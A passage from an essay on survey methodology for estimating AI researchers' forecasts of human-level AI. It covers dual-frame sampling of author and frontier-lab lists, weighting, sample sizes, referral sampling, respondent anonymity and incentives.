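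| Group | People | Share who expect it by 2035 | Number who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author list only | 16,500 | 30% | 4,950 |
| Lab list only | 3,500 | 65% | 2,275 |
| Both lists | 1,500 | 50% | 750 |
| Everyone | 21,500 | 37.1% | 7,975 |

Of the 18,000 people on the author list, 5,700 expect the milestone, so a perfect survey of authors would find 31.7%, more than five points below the true figure of 37.1%. In this example, 30% of lab staff are on the author list, which is close to the top of the plausible range. Counting the 1,500 people on both lists twice would give 37.9%.

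A real survey hears from only some of the people in each group, so the calculation has four steps:

1. Find out which lists each respondent is on. The surveyor can ask whether they work at a frontier lab and whether they published at one of the chosen venues in the sampled year.
2. Calculate the share who expect the milestone in each group.
3. Blend the two estimates for people on both lists. Some of them answered an invitation from the author list and others an invitation from the lab list.
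4. Multiply each group's share by its size, add the results and divide by the total number of people.

The blend in step 3 is

share = α × (estimate from the author list) + (1 − α) × (estimate from the lab list)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the two estimates are 46% and 54%, an α of one half gives 50%. A surveyor with many more answers from one list can give that list more weight, one of several options that Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, reviews.

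If the surveyor has both lists of names, it's easier to match them first and invite each person once. Matching can go wrong when several researchers share a name, and it's impossible if a company sends out the invitations without revealing who received them. Dual-frame estimation needs less information. As Lohr points out, the surveyor only has to know whether a respondent is also on the other list, not which entry is theirs. An organization that won't release individual answers may still agree to share summaries. A lab could, for example, report separate totals for staff who had published at the six venues and staff who hadn't.

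Respondents may misremember where they published, but in this example such errors would barely change the final figure. If a fifth of the people on both lists told the lab survey that they weren't on the author list, it would still be about 37%.

The overlap also provides a check. The estimates of 46% and 54% are for the same 1,500 people, so a gap much larger than chance would produce suggests that at least one set of respondents is skewed. A surveyor could save money by dropping everyone on the author list from the lab list, but would lose this check. The check can't detect a bias that affects both surveys equally. For example, if worried researchers are more likely to answer either invitation, the two estimates could agree and both be too high.

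A small second sample can noticeably change a survey's estimates. The 1997 National Survey of America's Families interviewed people by telephone, but about 20% of families in poverty had no phone. So interviewers also visited homes, asked whether there was a phone, and gave the full interview only to households without one. These households were 1,488 of the 44,461 surveyed. According to Lohr, including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

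For many other questions, the extra households changed the results little, but nobody could have known that without interviewing them. Joseph Waksberg, one of the survey's designers, still advised against this kind of complexity unless the payoff was reasonably good. The payoff is probably good enough for a survey of AI researchers, because the second list also provides separate results for lab staff, which the author list can't.

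### Why weighting by employer isn't enough

A cheaper option is to keep the author list and give more weight to the lab staff who answer. In the invented example, lab staff are 8% of the author list but 23% of the whole population, so each of their answers would count as about 2.8 answers.

This weighting would raise the estimate from 31.7% to 34.7%, closing just over half of the gap to the correct 37.1%. The rest of the error remains because weighting uses the 1,500 lab staff who publish to represent all 5,000, and only 50% of those who publish expect the milestone by 2035, compared with 65% of those who don't.

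Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on very few people. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) had 240 respondents from academia and 59 from industry, and frontier-lab staff are normally only a fraction of an industry group. If a survey has 14 lab respondents, one person changing their answer moves the lab result by seven percentage points. If lab staff are then weighted to 23% of the total, the same change moves the overall result by about 1.6 points.

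### How many lab staff have to answer?

For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is largest when p is 50%. The last column below assumes that 9% of the people invited respond, the rate for industry researchers in ESPAI's 2023 wave.

| Lab respondents | Margin of error | Invitations needed |
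|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±26 points | 160 |
| 20 | ±22 points | 220 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 560 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,100 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 2,200 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 4,400 |

Suppose the typical lab researcher expects HLMI in 14 years, the typical researcher elsewhere expects it in 24, and opinions within each group vary as much as assumed earlier for ESPAI. A survey of 20 lab staff would put the lab median between about 8 and 25 years. That range includes 24, so the survey couldn't show that the groups differ. With 100 lab staff, the range would be about 11 to 18 years, which is clearly below 24, so 100 is a reasonable minimum.

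Comparing two labs takes more respondents. With 100 from each, the difference between them would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

These numbers are achievable. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey about working conditions in AI, had 67 respondents from Google DeepMind alone. But response rates can be lower than 9%. Invitations for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) went to people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022, and only 6.2% of those who received one ended up in the sample. At that rate, 100 answers would take about 1,600 invitations.

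Another difficulty is that ESPAI shows most questions to only some respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 1,714 answers about HLMI from 2,778 respondents, and only about 250 for each of the 39 tasks. At these rates, the survey would need about 160 lab respondents to get 100 answers from lab staff about HLMI, and about 1,100 to get 100 answers about a single task. It would be much better to give every lab respondent the same few questions, even if that meant asking about fewer tasks.

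These margins cover only chance, so nonresponse bias could make even 400 answers misleading.

### Asking staff to invite their colleagues

Surveyors can recruit people by referral without a list of the group's members. In respondent-driven sampling, a surveyor starts with a few members and pays each to recruit usually up to three others, who then do the same. Public health researchers use this method for groups that nobody has a list of, such as people who inject drugs.

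People with many contacts are more likely to receive an invitation, so the method gives them less weight:

estimate = Σ(fᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if respondent i expects the milestone and 0 if not, and dᵢ is the number of people they know in the group. An engineer with 50 contacts counts a fifth as much as one with 10.

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, tested referral sampling by simulating 10,000 samples on each of 85 real social networks whose members' characteristics were already known. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, and the others were friendship networks at American schools. On average the estimates were almost exactly right, but estimates from individual samples varied greatly. To be as precise as a random sample for a typical characteristic, a referral sample had to be 5.9 times as large in the schools and 11 times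 as large in Colorado Springs.

By those figures, it would take between 590 and 1,100 people to match a random sample of 100 lab staff. The simulations assumed ideal conditions, such as everyone accepting their invitation. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* used nine field studies in six countries and also found that the common practice of doubling the sample may not be enough.

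Samples vary so much because people tend to know others like themselves. A safety researcher would probably invite other safety researchers, and the chain might never reach the team that designs chips. Goel and Salganik (2009) warn that such bottlenecks between groups make estimates less reliable. They also mention that people who don't inject drugs sometimes try to join studies of people who do, because the studies pay. A generous reward for lab staff could attract impostors too.

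Referral is still useful for interviews that aim to collect a range of arguments. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helps to find objections but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

### Making it safe to answer

A lab may restrict what its staff can say to outsiders, and cautious employees may assume that it does even when it doesn't. A survey can reduce the risk to employees by asking only for their forecasts, not the evidence behind them. The organizers can also ask each company in advance to confirm in writing that staff may take part, without giving it a veto over the results. If a company refuses, its staff could still be invited at their personal addresses, but fewer would probably accept the risk. The organizers should report the refusal with the results.

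Even forecasts can reveal something about a lab's work. If most of its researchers suddenly expected a milestone within a year, competitors would want to know why. Combining the labs' results or delaying publication by a few months would make the survey less useful to competitors.

A survey could reassure people before they answer, as Field and colleagues did. They read participants a script explaining that they spoke for themselves and not for their employer, could skip any question, and could withdraw within 48 hours. The published table identifies lab staff only as research scientists at a "Frontier AI Company". However, an appendix identifies one student's university as Stanford, which is more specific than the description the script promised, although the student may have agreed to it.

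Small teams make it harder to keep respondents anonymous. A lab might have only one woman with ten years' experience working on chips in its London office, so a data file with those details could identify her even without her name. The surveyor can replace exact values with broad ranges and leave the employer out of any public file of individual answers.

A minimum group size also helps. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* gives separate results only for employers above a cutoff, and the smallest group it reports is Apple, with 30 respondents. But a cutoff fails if readers can work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. If a survey publishes results for 140 people at five labs and for 137 people at four of them, anyone can calculate the combined results for the three people at the fifth lab.

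For very sensitive questions, respondents can hide their own answers with a coin. Each person tosses one in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals almost nothing about an individual, but the surveyor can still estimate the true share:

true share = 2 × (observed share of "yes") − 1

If 75% say "yes", the true share is about 50%. But this estimate is less precise, because with 100 respondents the margin of error grows from 10 points to about 17.

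### A reward that matters to well-paid staff

The $50 reward that worked for conference authors may mean little to an engineer at a frontier lab. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more to see what difference it makes. The surveyor could randomly offer half of the lab staff $50 and the other half $500. If the larger reward brought in many more people and their answers were similar to those of the $50 group, nonresponse would be less of a concern.

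Paying 200 lab staff $500 each would cost $100,000, about as much as AI Impacts reports spending on rewards for some 2,000 people. A five-minute questionnaire might persuade more busy staff to respond than extra money would. So might a donation to a charity they choose or an early look at how their answers compare with those from other labs.

### What every survey should report

Even without a second list, a survey of AI researchers can show how well it covers the labs by asking for respondents' current employer, with each frontier lab as a separate option instead of a single "industry" category.

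The survey should also record where each person worked when they wrote the paper that put them on the list. This would separate people who joined a lab after writing the paper from those who already worked there. The paper usually lists the author's employer, so recording it takes little extra work.

A survey should report a separate response rate for each large employer, which requires finding out where nonrespondents work. AI Impacts looked up 589 nonrespondents in 2023, but if 5% of them worked at frontier labs, that would be only about 30 people. Checking all 18,459 people on the contact list at two minutes each would take about 615 hours. Comparing the list with the names in model reports would be quicker, though it would miss some lab staff.

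Finally, the survey should report lab staff's answers separately, with the number of respondents and the margin of error. If too few lab staff respond for their answers to be published safely, it should still report how many did, so readers can see whether "AI researchers" includes 200 people from the frontier labs or only 12.
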